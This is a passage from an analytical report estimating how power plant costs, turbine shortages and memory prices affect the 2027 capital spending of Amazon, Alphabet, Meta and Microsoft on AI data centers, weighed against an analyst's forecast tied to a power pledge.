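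These investments provide the electricity that technology companies have contracted to buy. For example, Southern owns Georgia Power, so the nuclear upgrades that Google is supporting are an investment for Southern and part of an electricity contract for Google. Adding the full cost of the upgrades to Google's capex as well would count the same construction twice.

The utilities announced their plans before the companies signed the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused the increases. The plans also suggest that utilities didn't expect their largest customers to start building most of their own plants, even though Trump had been pressing for that for months and the plan for a special PJM auction was already public. If technology companies did so, these utilities would have fewer plants to build and should eventually lower their forecasts.

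Utilities may also lower them because developers' requests can overstate demand. Southern was discussing more than 75 gigawatts of possible large projects in Alabama and Georgia, and Oncor had requests for 225 gigawatts, equal to about a fifth of the country's generating capacity. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Argus Media that few forecasts allow for developers who approach several utilities about the same project, or for projects that are badly delayed. Dominion's finance chief, Steven Ridge, answered that signed agreements more than covered its forecast of data center demand through 2045.

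## What power plants cost beside chips, and how fast they can be bought

Even a technology company that bought all its own power plants would spend far more on chips. A gas plant big enough for 1 gigawatt of AI computing costs about $2.2 billion, while the data center costs $35 billion or more. If the companies bought a plant for every gigawatt that forecasters expect them to add in 2027, they would spend about $43 billion, a quarter of the $170 billion gap between Munster's forecast and the consensus. Turbine makers couldn't supply that many plants in time. But Munster's best argument is this shortage, because a company can't use chips without power, so a little more power could allow much more spending on chips.

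### What 1 gigawatt of AI data center costs

In late 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that 1 gigawatt of AI data center capacity cost about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein based this on the cost of one rack, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Each rack cost $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million was for computing hardware and $2.5 million was for the building, cooling and electrical equipment.

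| Part of the data center | Share of cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Other processors (CPUs) | 3% | $1.1 billion |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4–0.5 billion |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | Nearly a third | $11–12 billion |
| – including generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| – including transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
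| – including batteries for brief power failures | 4% | $1.4 billion |

Nvidia's gross profit was 29% of the total, or about $10 billion per gigawatt, nearly five times the price of the gas plant.

Nvidia's estimate was $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, much higher than Bernstein's $35 billion. Bernstein's analyst, Stacy Rasgon, thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later generations of chips, which would cost more per rack and per gigawatt. A company can spend less than $35 billion by using chips designed for its own work, as Google and Amazon often do. Rasgon estimated that this would save about 19%, bringing the total to roughly $28 billion.

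Newer estimates are closer to Nvidia's. Foxconn chairman Young Liu, whose company assembles AI servers, said a 1-gigawatt data center using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Its 3,557 racks, at $9.1 million each, would cost $32.4 billion, or 69% of the total, compared with 58% for computing hardware in Bernstein's earlier estimate.

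Memory accounts for much of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected a Vera Rubin rack to cost $7.8 million, against about $4 million for the previous generation. Memory made up a quarter of the new price. Bernstein thought even that estimate was too low. It expected the fastest type of memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and said it could reproduce Morgan Stanley's figure only by assuming a price of about $16.60. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein expected Nvidia to pass the increase on to its customers.

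The two banks' estimates differ by $1.3 million a rack, or $4.6 billion over 3,557 racks. That is more than twice the price of a gas plant for the same data center, so using the wrong memory price would cause a larger error in a cost estimate than leaving out the power plant.

### Adding a gas plant

The research firm BloombergNEF found that an average combined-cycle gas plant cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025 (Saul, *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says*). These plants burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second, which produces more electricity from the same fuel. At that price, a 1-gigawatt plant costs $2.16 billion and adds about 4–6% to the cost of the data center it powers.

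| Estimate for 1 gigawatt | Data center | Increase from adding a gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, late 2025 | $35 billion | 6.2% |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin chips | $47 billion | 4.6% |
| Nvidia, low end | $50 billion | 4.3% |
| Nvidia, high end | $60 billion | 3.6% |

The plant may cost somewhat more by now. In late 2025 an analyst suggested a price of $2,500 per kilowatt to Scott Strazik, chief executive of the turbine maker GE Vernova. Strazik called it "a practical illustration of where the market is today", Utility Dive reported. At that price, the plant would add 5.3% to Foxconn's total instead of 4.6%.

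Bernstein's $35 billion includes $2.1 billion for "generators and turbines", almost exactly the price of the gas plant, but that money is probably for backup generators rather than the main power supply. Almost every large AI site was running on grid power when Bernstein made the estimate, and such a site has generators mainly for emergencies, so they may run for only a few hours a year. Bernstein doesn't separate backup from main power, however, and if its figure includes some turbines for everyday use, the new plant would add less than the table suggests.

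Some companies can avoid paying for both on-site turbines and backup generators. Pandey and colleagues describe sites in Memphis, Tennessee, and Abilene, Texas, that opened with only the turbines, which become the backup when the grid connection arrives. Five of Abilene's ten turbines are adapted from jet engines, and the other five are industrial models. The two types cost between $1.5 billion and $2 billion per gigawatt. If Bernstein's $2.1 billion is all for backup, a company that used such turbines for both jobs would spend no more than it would have on backup generators alone.

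This works best for training AI models, because a training run can tolerate an occasional interruption. A company whose data center handles customers' requests all day would need more protection against outages while it waited for a grid connection.

### Spare units, fuel cells and solar power

A single gas plant is much less reliable than the grid. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes that a combined-cycle plant is out of service 9% of the time, or 788 hours a year, mostly for planned maintenance. Pandey and colleagues put the average reliability of the US grid at 99.93%, or about six hours without power a year. A data center that relies on its own plant therefore needs spare capacity, which raises the cost.

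Spare capacity is cheaper with small machines. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200-megawatt data center with 26 gas engines of 11 megawatts each. Twenty-three run at about 80% of full power, so the others can make up the difference if one fails, and three more are available during repairs. The company has to buy 286 megawatts of engines, 43% more than the data center needs. Nine 30-megawatt turbines could do the same job with 35% extra. With the largest turbines, the simplest way to get a spare may be to build a second power plant.

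Real projects can need even more generating capacity. For a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the supplier VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines. The 1.4 gigawatts includes only the computing equipment, and most of the extra capacity is for cooling and other needs at peak demand. Spare units add another 10–17%. In Ohio, Meta and the pipeline company Williams are building a plant with 306 megawatts of equipment to deliver 200. It combines four models of turbine and engine, apparently because Williams used whatever it could get soonest.

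Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. They emit little air pollution other than carbon dioxide, so permits are easier to get, and a supplier can install them in weeks. But the cells wear out after five or six years and need replacing.

Solar power with batteries requires the largest initial investment. S&P Global compared it with a gas plant for a hypothetical 627-megawatt data center in West Texas and put the cost over 20 years at $6.2 billion for solar and $2.9 billion for gas. Those totals include running costs, including fuel for the gas plant. At S&P Global's prices, the gas plant would cost $1.4 billion to build. The solar farm would cost $4.9 billion, because it would need 2,705 megawatts of panels and 903 megawatts of ten-hour batteries. A company that chose solar would therefore have much higher capex but no fuel bill.

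| Power supply for 1 gigawatt of computing | Construction cost | Increase in Foxconn's $47 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One combined-cycle gas plant, no spare | $2.2 billion | 5% |
| Gas engines with the same extra capacity as Shackelford County | $2.8–3.3 billion | 6–7% |
| Fuel cells, no spares | $3–4 billion | 6–9% |
| Two combined-cycle gas plants | $4.3 billion | 9% |
| Solar panels and batteries | $7.9 billion | 17% |

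S&P Global sized the solar farm for average conditions, so it couldn't supply the whole data center through several dark or snowy days. But the calculation also leaves out tax credits, which could reduce the farm's price. Most companies in a hurry have chosen gas, and a reasonable estimate is that their power plants cost 5–9% of the cost of the data center.

### Electricity as a share of yearly costs

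A company that keeps the pledge through its electricity rates will care more about yearly costs. The research group Epoch AI estimated these at $8.5 billion for a data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a big American technology company and running on grid power. The estimate spreads the purchase price of the chips and buildings over their expected lifetimes and includes the cost of capital.

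Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%. The calculation adds 14% to 1 gigawatt for cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI assumes the data center uses an average of 71% of the resulting 1.14 gigawatts, or about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $591 million.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. If the company had to replace them after three years, the data center would cost about $13 billion a year and electricity would be less than 5% of the total. If they lasted seven years, the total would be $7 billion and electricity's share a little over 8%. Bernstein and Foxconn both put the electricity bill at $1.3 billion. Bernstein used a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and, judging by the arithmetic, assumed that the data center runs at full power all year. Putting that bill into Epoch AI's model would double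 electricity's share to 14%.

These figures make Munster's claim that technology companies are "happy to pay for power" plausible. If covering the full cost of its power raised a company's electricity rate by a fifth, Epoch AI's model implies an added cost of about $120 million a year, or 1.4% of the cost of running the data center. Investors would hardly notice the increase, and none of it would be capex.

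### The most that power plants could add in 2027

The effect on capex would plausibly be largest if the companies bought new gas plants to power everything they build. Creative Strategies cites industry estimates that AI chips needed 6 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025 and would need about 12 in 2026, with additional needs approaching 20 in 2027. At $2,157 per kilowatt, gas plants for 20 gigawatts would cost $43 billion, or 25% of Munster's $170 billion gap.

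Reaching even that figure requires several generous assumptions:

- The four companies in Munster's forecast build all 20 gigawatts, and all of it is in the United States, where the pledge applies.
- They own every plant, so that no utility, landlord or power producer pays for any of it.
- They pay the whole price in 2027.
- They wouldn't have bought any of the plants without the pledge.
- Analysts have included none of the cost in their forecasts.

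None of these assumptions is likely to be completely true. Other companies, including OpenAI and xAI, are building some of the capacity, and several of the four prefer contracts that keep the plants on another company's balance sheet. The table shows how much the result changes when some of the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Spending in 2027 | Share of the $170 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 gigawatts of gas plants at $2,157 per kilowatt | $43 billion | 25% |
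| The same plants at $2,500 per kilowatt | $50 billion | 29% |
| 25 gigawatts, the growth Goldman Sachs forecast for US data centers | $54 billion | 32% |
| 20 gigawatts with gas engines and spares, at the top of the price range | $66 billion | 39% |
| 20 gigawatts with the most expensive fuel cells | $80 billion | 47% |
| 20 gigawatts with solar panels and batteries | $157 billion | 92% |
| The companies own a quarter of the gas plants | $11 billion | 6% |
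| They own a quarter and pay a third of the price in 2027 | $4 billion | 2% |

Only solar power comes close to filling the gap. Filling it would take about 86 gigawatts of panels, which is probably more than the American solar industry could install in a year even if it had no other customers.

The last two rows seem the most realistic, though the one-quarter and one-third are only illustrations. Orders for equipment provide a rough check. Pandey and colleagues found that by December 2025, 12 suppliers had each won more than 400 megawatts of orders for on-site gas power at American data centers, or at least 4.8 gigawatts in total. At $2,000 per kilowatt, 4.8 gigawatts would cost $9.6 billion, about 6% of the gap, even if the technology companies owned all of the equipment and paid for it in 2027. The true total was higher because some suppliers had won much larger orders, but all of those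 orders came before the pledge.

The companies might also pay deposits in 2027 for plants that open later, but these should be small compared with the full price. If a company reserved turbines at $600 per kilowatt and paid 10% in advance, the deposit would be $60 million per gigawatt, or $2.4 billion for 40 gigawatts.

Chips matter more to the budget than power plants do. If each of the 20 gigawatts costs $47 billion instead of $35 billion, the total rises by $240 billion, which is more than Munster's entire $170 billion gap. Not all of the new data centers will use Vera Rubin chips, and the four companies won't build all of them. Still, an analyst who hadn't updated the price of a rack could have missed most of the gap without making any mistake about power.

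### Turbine makers' order books

A technology company that decided in March 2026 to build a large gas plant would have trouble getting one before 2030. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power dominate the market for large turbines. In the past they typically took orders about 20 months before shipping. By December 2025 they were taking orders for 2028 and 2029, according to Pandey and colleagues. In July 2026 GE Vernova was accepting reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

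GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog reached 116 gigawatts by the middle of 2026, up from 100 three months earlier. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) divides it into 53 gigawatts of firm orders and 63 of reserved factory slots. GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts that quarter. It planned to reach an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the next quarter, then 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If it meets those targets, it will finish delivering the 116 gigawatts in about early 2031.

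Demand kept growing faster than output. ServerNews' Russian-language report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) says GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 gigawatts of gas turbines in the first nine months of 2026, more than two and a half years' production at the new rate. The company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year. Data center operators made up about a fifth of its roughly 100 gas customers, so technology companies have to compete with utilities and foreign governments for factory slots.

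Turbine manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because previous booms ended badly. In 2001 GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines, partly because power companies expected the internet to increase demand for electricity. Orders collapsed after the dot-com bubble burst and Enron failed. GE's and Siemens's annual production each fell below 10 gigawatts at some point between 2017 and 2022. GE Vernova is now adding hundreds of machines to its existing factories, but it plans to produce only about half as much in 2030 as GE shipped in 2001.

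Even a manufacturer that wanted to expand faster would need more turbine blades, which have to withstand extreme heat. Pandey and colleagues identify only four Western companies that make them, and these companies also supply aircraft engine makers. The blade makers are much smaller than their customers and could lose heavily if they built new factories and the AI boom ended.

After the turbine arrives, a large combined-cycle plant takes about two more years to build and test, so a company that reserved a 2031 turbine might not get power until 2033. BloombergNEF found that the time needed to bring a gas plant online rose 23% between 2023 and 2025, enough to turn a four-year project into one of almost five years (Marshall, 2026, *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*).

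A plant that connects to the grid also has to wait for its connection. Pandey and colleagues put the time from requesting a connection to operating at five years for most kinds of power plant, while Creative Strategies says the queues have reached six years or more. Projects in the queue total about 2.3 terawatts, roughly twice the capacity of every power plant in the country. Grid operators have to study even the many projects that will never open.

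Data centers also have to wait to connect to the grid. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts every month, yet the grid operator had approved just over 1 gigawatt in a year. A company can avoid some of this wait by generating power on site and staying off the grid, but it will still need an air pollution permit, which can take a year or more to get, even in Texas.

### Equipment that could arrive in 2027

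Smaller machines are easier to get. The table uses the delivery times Pandey and colleagues reported in December 2025 and assumes that a company ordered on the day it signed the pledge. Delivery times were rising, so the dates are probably a little early.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery time | Delivery if ordered in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | March 2027 to March 2029 |
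| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | September 2027 to March 2029 |
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | June 2027 to March 2028 |

Jet-engine turbines take two to four weeks to install. The larger gas engines can take ten months, so a company that received them in June 2027 might not have power until 2028. The company might still record most of the cost in 2027.

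Some companies have found faster ways to get generating equipment. The developer Fermi America is buying used or refurbished turbines, which can arrive in less than a year. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene campus for OpenAI and Oracle, ordered 1.2 gigawatts of turbines from Boom Supersonic, which was developing a passenger jet. Wärtsilä, best known for ship engines, had signed contracts to supply 800 megawatts at American data centers.

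These suppliers are too small to provide 20 gigawatts in a year. Bloom Energy, the main maker of fuel cells for data centers, hoped to be able to produce 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. The Caterpillar subsidiary that makes xAI's rented turbines produced 1.2 gigawatts in its best recent year. Boom did not expect to reach 2 gigawatts a year until the end of 2028. Other engine makers will add to this, but technology companies probably can't buy nearly as much for 2027 as the $43 billion estimate assumes.

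The technology companies could also buy turbines from someone nearer the front of the queue, or buy a developer that already had some on order, and they can afford to. That would increase their capex and give them power sooner, but the previous buyer would have to wait, so the country as a whole would get no more electricity. If the previous buyer was a utility, its other customers might pay more for power, which is what the companies promised to prevent.

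### Paying more for the same power

Shortages can raise spending on power even when companies get no more of it. BloombergNEF's 66% increase implies that a plant costing $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025 would have cost about $1,300 per kilowatt in 2023. At those prices, 20 gigawatts of plants would have cost about $26 billion in 2023 and $43 billion in 2025, a $17 billion increase for the same capacity.

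Turbine prices explain only some of the increase in plant costs. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, 195% more than in 2019, according to Marshall (2026), in *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says*. That is a rise of about $400 over eight years, whereas BloombergNEF found that the cost of whole plants had risen by about $860 per kilowatt in two. Labor, land, pipelines and grid connections must account for much of the difference, along with changes in the kinds of project that utilities proposed. The energy writer orestisdel similarly warns in *Inside America’s Gas Rush* that the average plant in 2025 may not be comparable with the average plant in 2023.

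Turbine prices were still rising in late 2026. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) describes buyers reserving factory slots years ahead, and ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. Turbines make up 20–30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, so a 50% increase would raise the plant's cost by 10–15%. For 20 gigawatts, that would add $4 billion to $6 billion, mostly after 2027, because buyers pay much of the price as the equipment arrives.

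GE Vernova's orders are growing much faster than its deliveries. In the second quarter of 2026, orders in its power division rose 134% to $16.7 billion, while revenue rose only 14% to $5.5 billion. Turbines ordered in 2026 will still be arriving after 2030, so an investor who expected those orders to become capex in 2027 would be several years early. This long delivery schedule fits Munster's phrase "higher capex for longer".

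### Power as a limit on chip purchases

Munster could object that this comparison treats a power plant as one more item in the budget, even though power also determines when a company can use its chips. A company has little reason to put $32 billion of racks in a data center that has no electricity. If it finds another gigawatt, it can go ahead with the whole $47 billion project, so each dollar it spends on a gas plant could lead to about $22 of other spending.

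On that reasoning, a small amount of extra power would make Munster right. A gigawatt of data center and its gas plant cost about $49 billion together. If the pledge allowed the four companies to build 3.5 gigawatts more in 2027 than analysts expected, their capex would rise by the full $170 billion, of which only about $7.5 billion would be for power plants.

The companies have reason to hurry. Foxconn's Liu said that hardware depreciation at a 1-gigawatt data center would be six times its electricity bill, or about $7.8 billion a year. Chips waiting for power would therefore lose about $650 million in value every month. Over three and a half months, that loss would equal the cost of a gas plant. Pandey and colleagues' revenue estimate implies that opening six months early would bring in at least two and a half times the cost of the turbines, not counting spares.

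Creative Strategies also considers power the most important limit on AI construction. It thinks power could run short in 2027 and 2028, as growth in renewable power slows before enough new gas plants are ready. In 2025 the country added only 80% of the generating capacity the industry had predicted, and the shortfall was worst in the kinds of plant that data centers most need.

But if power limits chip purchases, a shortage can reduce capex as easily as extra supply can raise it. If 3.5 gigawatts of the expected power arrived a year late, the companies might postpone part of the $170 billion of spending that depends on it, though they would still have to pay for chips they had already ordered. Total spending over several years might not change much, but 2027 spending could fall short of Munster's forecast because the companies couldn't get all the power they wanted.

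Power also has to be the only thing in short supply, and the price of memory suggests that it isn't. If memory makers can't produce enough for another gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks, opening another power plant won't put more chips into service. Companies would compete for the same memory and pay more for it. Capex might still rise, but it would be because of higher chip prices.

The pledge would also have to produce power that the companies couldn't otherwise have obtained by 2027. It can't create turbines, and promising to pay for new plants increases demand for turbines. It might help more with projects that already have equipment on order. A utility or state commission may approve a connection sooner if the data center has agreed to pay for it, and a grid operator may accept a new customer earlier if it can use the customer's backup generators on the few days when power is scarce. Either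 could bring forward billions of dollars of chip purchases at little cost. To show this, Munster would need to identify data centers that opened earlier because of the pledge.

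## What the companies budgeted afterwards, and why

By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $720–740 billion that year, about $85 billion more than they had planned when they signed the pledge. They mainly cited memory chip prices and the need for more computing capacity. One $5 billion revision was for an energy developer that Alphabet had bought. None of them gave the pledge as a reason. Yet spending in 2027 may well grow by close to the 40% Munster predicted.

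### Guidance from January to October

The companies update their spending plans when they report quarterly results. The table uses guidance collected by Platformonomics.

| Company | January–February | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
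| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (estimate) | $190 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | more than $640 billion | $695–725 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Most of the increase came in late April, eight weeks after the signing. This timing supports Munster less than it seems to, because $50 billion of that month's $65 billion increase was at Microsoft, where the earlier figure was a low outside estimate. Analysts' average forecast for Microsoft was $152 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026), or $154.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Microsoft's plan was at least $35 billion above either.

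Analysts don't seem to have expected the pledge to cost Alphabet much in 2026. S&P Global's *Alphabet postQ snapshot* (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for the company's capex was $179.3 billion just before its April results. That was slightly below the midpoint of the range Alphabet had announced a month before the pledge was signed.

### How Microsoft went from $190 billion to $170 billion

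Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the $190 billion forecast on the company's April earnings call. It included about $25 billion for higher component prices (Microsoft, 2026). Without that amount, the forecast would have been about $165 billion, still more than analysts expected.

In July Microsoft cut the figure to about $175 billion without planning to build any less. It now expected its data centers to last 25 years instead of 15, which changed how it accounts for leases. Accountants commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least three-quarters of a building's remaining life. A 15-year lease on a new data center used to cover the building's whole expected life but now covers only 60% of it, so it can be an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex. Microsoft (2026) said its spending plans for 2026 were otherwise the same as in April.

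In October, Hood lowered Microsoft's spending forecast to about $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity that Microsoft had ordered (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the three months to September, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*).

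| Forecast for 2026 | As Microsoft reported it | Using April's accounting | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $190 billion | $190 billion | First figure for the calendar year |
| July | $175 billion | $190 billion | $15 billion of leases no longer counted as capex |
| October | $170 billion | $185 billion | Late deliveries from other companies |

Under the accounting used in April, the four companies' October total would be $735–755 billion. The midpoint of that range, $745 billion, is $100 billion higher than the midpoint in early March.

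### The reasons for a $100 billion increase

The companies' explanations cover about three-quarters of that $100 billion.

| Reason | Change in the 2026 total |
|---|---|
| Component prices, mainly memory (Microsoft $25 billion, Amazon $20 billion, Meta up to $10 billion) | +$55 billion |
| Faster delivery of capacity (Alphabet) | +$15 billion |
| Investment related to Intersect, an energy developer (Alphabet) | +$5 billion |
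| Late deliveries (Microsoft) | −$5 billion |
| Rest of the gap between Microsoft's first figure and the early estimate | +$25 billion |
| Later increases in the bottom of Meta's range | +$5 billion |
| Total | +$100 billion |

Amazon kept its plan at $200 billion in April, then raised it to $220 billion in July, citing higher memory prices. It said even the larger budget would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either.

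It is less certain what Meta's $10 billion was for, because the company didn't say how much of it was for components. In its April release, Meta cited "higher component pricing this year, particularly memory". Tom's Hardware also mentions the rising cost of land, power and skilled workers, the closest of the explanations to Munster's. Some of the $10 billion could be for power, though Meta singled out memory.

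Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the July increase was mainly due to "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity". At an investor conference on 3 March, the day before the signing, she had explained that if builders finish a data center early, Alphabet can install chips in it sooner, which moves spending planned for one year into the year before (Alphabet, 2026). Some of the $15 billion may therefore be money that Alphabet would otherwise have spent in 2027.

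Ashkenazi also explained that Alphabet sets its budget by adding up the computing its own products and cloud customers will need, working out what equipment that requires, and pricing it. In April, after Alphabet had signed the pledge, she still listed energy as a running cost, separate from capex.

It is also normal for Alphabet to raise its capital spending forecast during the year. It forecast about $75 billion for 2025 and spent $91 billion, or 22% more. By October 2026, the midpoint of its forecast range for 2026 had risen only 11%, from $180 billion to $200 billion.

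### Memory prices

Servers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. The research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for DRAM rose about 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and it projected a further rise of 58–63% in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. TrendForce expected flash prices to rise 70–75% in the second quarter. According to Tom's Hardware, data centers were using 70% of the world's memory output, and manufacturers had already committed all the flash they would make in 2026.

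Higher prices raise capex without adding any servers. While the companies were raising their budgets, TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments from 20% to 13%, because manufacturers couldn't get enough of the small chips that manage a server's power supply and monitor its condition. An investor who looked only at the budgets could easily have thought the companies were installing more servers than planned.

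Higher memory prices do not increase a server's electricity use, so the $55 billion in the table creates no need for new power plants. Memory chips are also made of silicon, so the largest stated reason for the increase is the opposite of Munster's shift "from silicon to power".

However, the companies' response to memory prices supports Munster's claim that they are willing to pay for power. Microsoft kept buying despite $25 billion of higher component costs in one year. Hood said that the prices in its newer cloud contracts could reflect those costs. A company in that position is unlikely to delay a data center over a few hundred million dollars in extra electricity costs.

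Memory prices could also make capex fall. They have dropped sharply after past shortages, when manufacturers expanded and demand slowed. If that happened again in 2027, the companies could build everything they had planned and still spend less than forecast.

### Alphabet's purchase of Intersect

Alphabet's April revision supports Munster's view better than anything else in the companies' budgets. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi raised the capital spending range by $5 billion to include "investment related to the acquisition of Intersect", the developer that gave Google an in-house team for building power plants.

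The $5 billion is presumably what Alphabet expected to spend on Intersect's projects during the rest of 2026. It excludes the $5.9 billion purchase price, which Alphabet didn't count as capex. Intersect would otherwise have paid to build those projects itself, so buying a developer can raise a technology company's capex even if nobody builds an extra power plant.

The pledge probably didn't cause the purchase, because the deal closed in March and companies usually negotiate a purchase of this size for months. Alphabet may still have been responding to pressure from Trump before the signing.

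The amount is also small, at less than 3% of Alphabet's April budget and 0.7% of the four companies' October total. If all four had bought similar developers and spent $5 billion on each, the $20 billion total would be 12% of the $170 billion gap between Munster's forecast and the consensus. Alphabet's spending on Intersect could grow in 2027, because the current figure covers only part of a year and power plants take several years to build, but Alphabet has given no forecast for it.

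### The split between chips and buildings

The share of Microsoft's capex going to long-lived assets fell, whereas a shift in spending from chips to power should have raised it, because power plants last for decades. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half of the company's $34.9 billion in capex went to processors in the quarter to September 2025. In each of the first two quarters of 2026, about two-thirds went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Spending on land, buildings and other long-lived assets therefore fell from about $17 billion in the 2025 quarter to $11 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $14 billion in the second. Creative Strategies estimated a similar shift toward equipment for hyperscalers in general.

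Part of this shift may come from prices and accounting. Higher memory prices raise the equipment share even if a company buys no more servers. Microsoft also counts the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when it begins, so one large data center lease can change the split. Since July, fewer of its data center leases have counted as capex, so its equipment share should rise further even if it builds just as many data centers.

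Alphabet's figures seem to show a similar move toward equipment, until one checks where it counts networking.

| Period | Larger part of spending | Smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 | 60%: servers | 40%: data centers and networking |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 65%: servers and networking | 35%: data centers |

Alphabet had moved networking equipment from the data center category to the server category. Bernstein estimates that networking makes up 13% of the total cost of a typical AI data center. If Alphabet spends a similar share, data centers alone rose from 27% of its spending to 35%, while servers fell from 60% to 52%. The data center share increased as long as networking is more than 5% of Alphabet's total.

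An extra eight percentage points would be about $4 billion in that quarter. Some of this could be for Intersect's power plants, if Alphabet counts them with its data centers. But Alphabet had said in July that it was completing capacity faster than expected, and faster construction would have the same effect. The split doesn't list power separately, so investors can't tell which explains the increase. Alphabet's figures are compatible with a small shift of the kind Munster described, while Microsoft's are evidence against one.

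### What companies and analysts expect for 2027

None of the four companies had published a figure for 2027 by the end of October, but they all expected to keep spending heavily. Alphabet had said since April that its capex would increase significantly. Amazon said in October that it would spend "meaningfully more". Microsoft expected its capex to grow in the fiscal year ending June 2027, and Meta said in July that it was trying to maximize its capacity in 2026 and 2027.

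This wording could mean an increase of 20% or 100%. In October 2025 Alphabet told investors to expect a "significant increase" in capital spending in 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and its first budget for that year was about twice what it had spent in 2025.

Outside forecasts have risen considerably since March. In August Morgan Stanley predicted that cloud capex worldwide would grow 30% in 2027 to $1.2 trillion, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026). That was $170 billion more than it had forecast before the second-quarter results. The bank cited demand for AI that continued to exceed supply. In October TrendForce raised its growth forecast for a group of nine companies from 50% to 60%. The group includes Oracle and four Chinese companies as well as Munster's four, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

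| Forecast for 2027 | Date | Companies | Spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as given by Munster | March | The four | about $740 billion | 14% |
| Munster | March | The four | about $910 billion | 40% |
| Consensus, as given by Kindig | August | The four | $934.5 billion | 28% |
| Morgan Stanley | August | Cloud companies worldwide | $1.2 trillion | 30% |
| Platformonomics | October | The four | about $1 trillion | 35–39% |
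| TrendForce | October | Nine companies | more than $1.5 trillion | 60% |

The consensus forecast for the four companies' capital spending rose by nearly $195 billion between March and August. About half of the increase came from applying the old 14% growth rate to a larger 2026 budget, and the other half came from analysts expecting faster growth. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast after the companies' second-quarter results, which suggests that analysts were responding to new budgets rather than to the pledge.

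The 14% forecast now looks much too low. The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. If they kept spending $210 billion a quarter, they would spend $840 billion in 2027, 15% more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. Growth of 40% would take them to about $1.02 trillion. They could reach that total by increasing their spending about 7% each quarter from the roughly $215 billion that their guidance implies for the last quarter of 2026.

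The final growth rate will depend partly on when the companies record their spending. Suppose they were going to spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, a 37% increase. If $20 billion of equipment arrives in January 2027 instead of December 2026, the increase becomes 44%, even though the companies have bought the same things. Late deliveries like Microsoft's could therefore make Munster's forecast look better.

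Amazon could have the opposite effect. Platformonomics, which includes finance leases in its count, estimates that Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter and about $179 billion over the first nine months. To finish near its $220 billion forecast, Amazon would have to cut its spending almost in half in the fourth quarter. If it repeated its third-quarter spending, the four companies' total for 2026 would be close to $770 billion, and a total of $1 trillion in 2027 would be growth of only 30%.

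### Free cash flow

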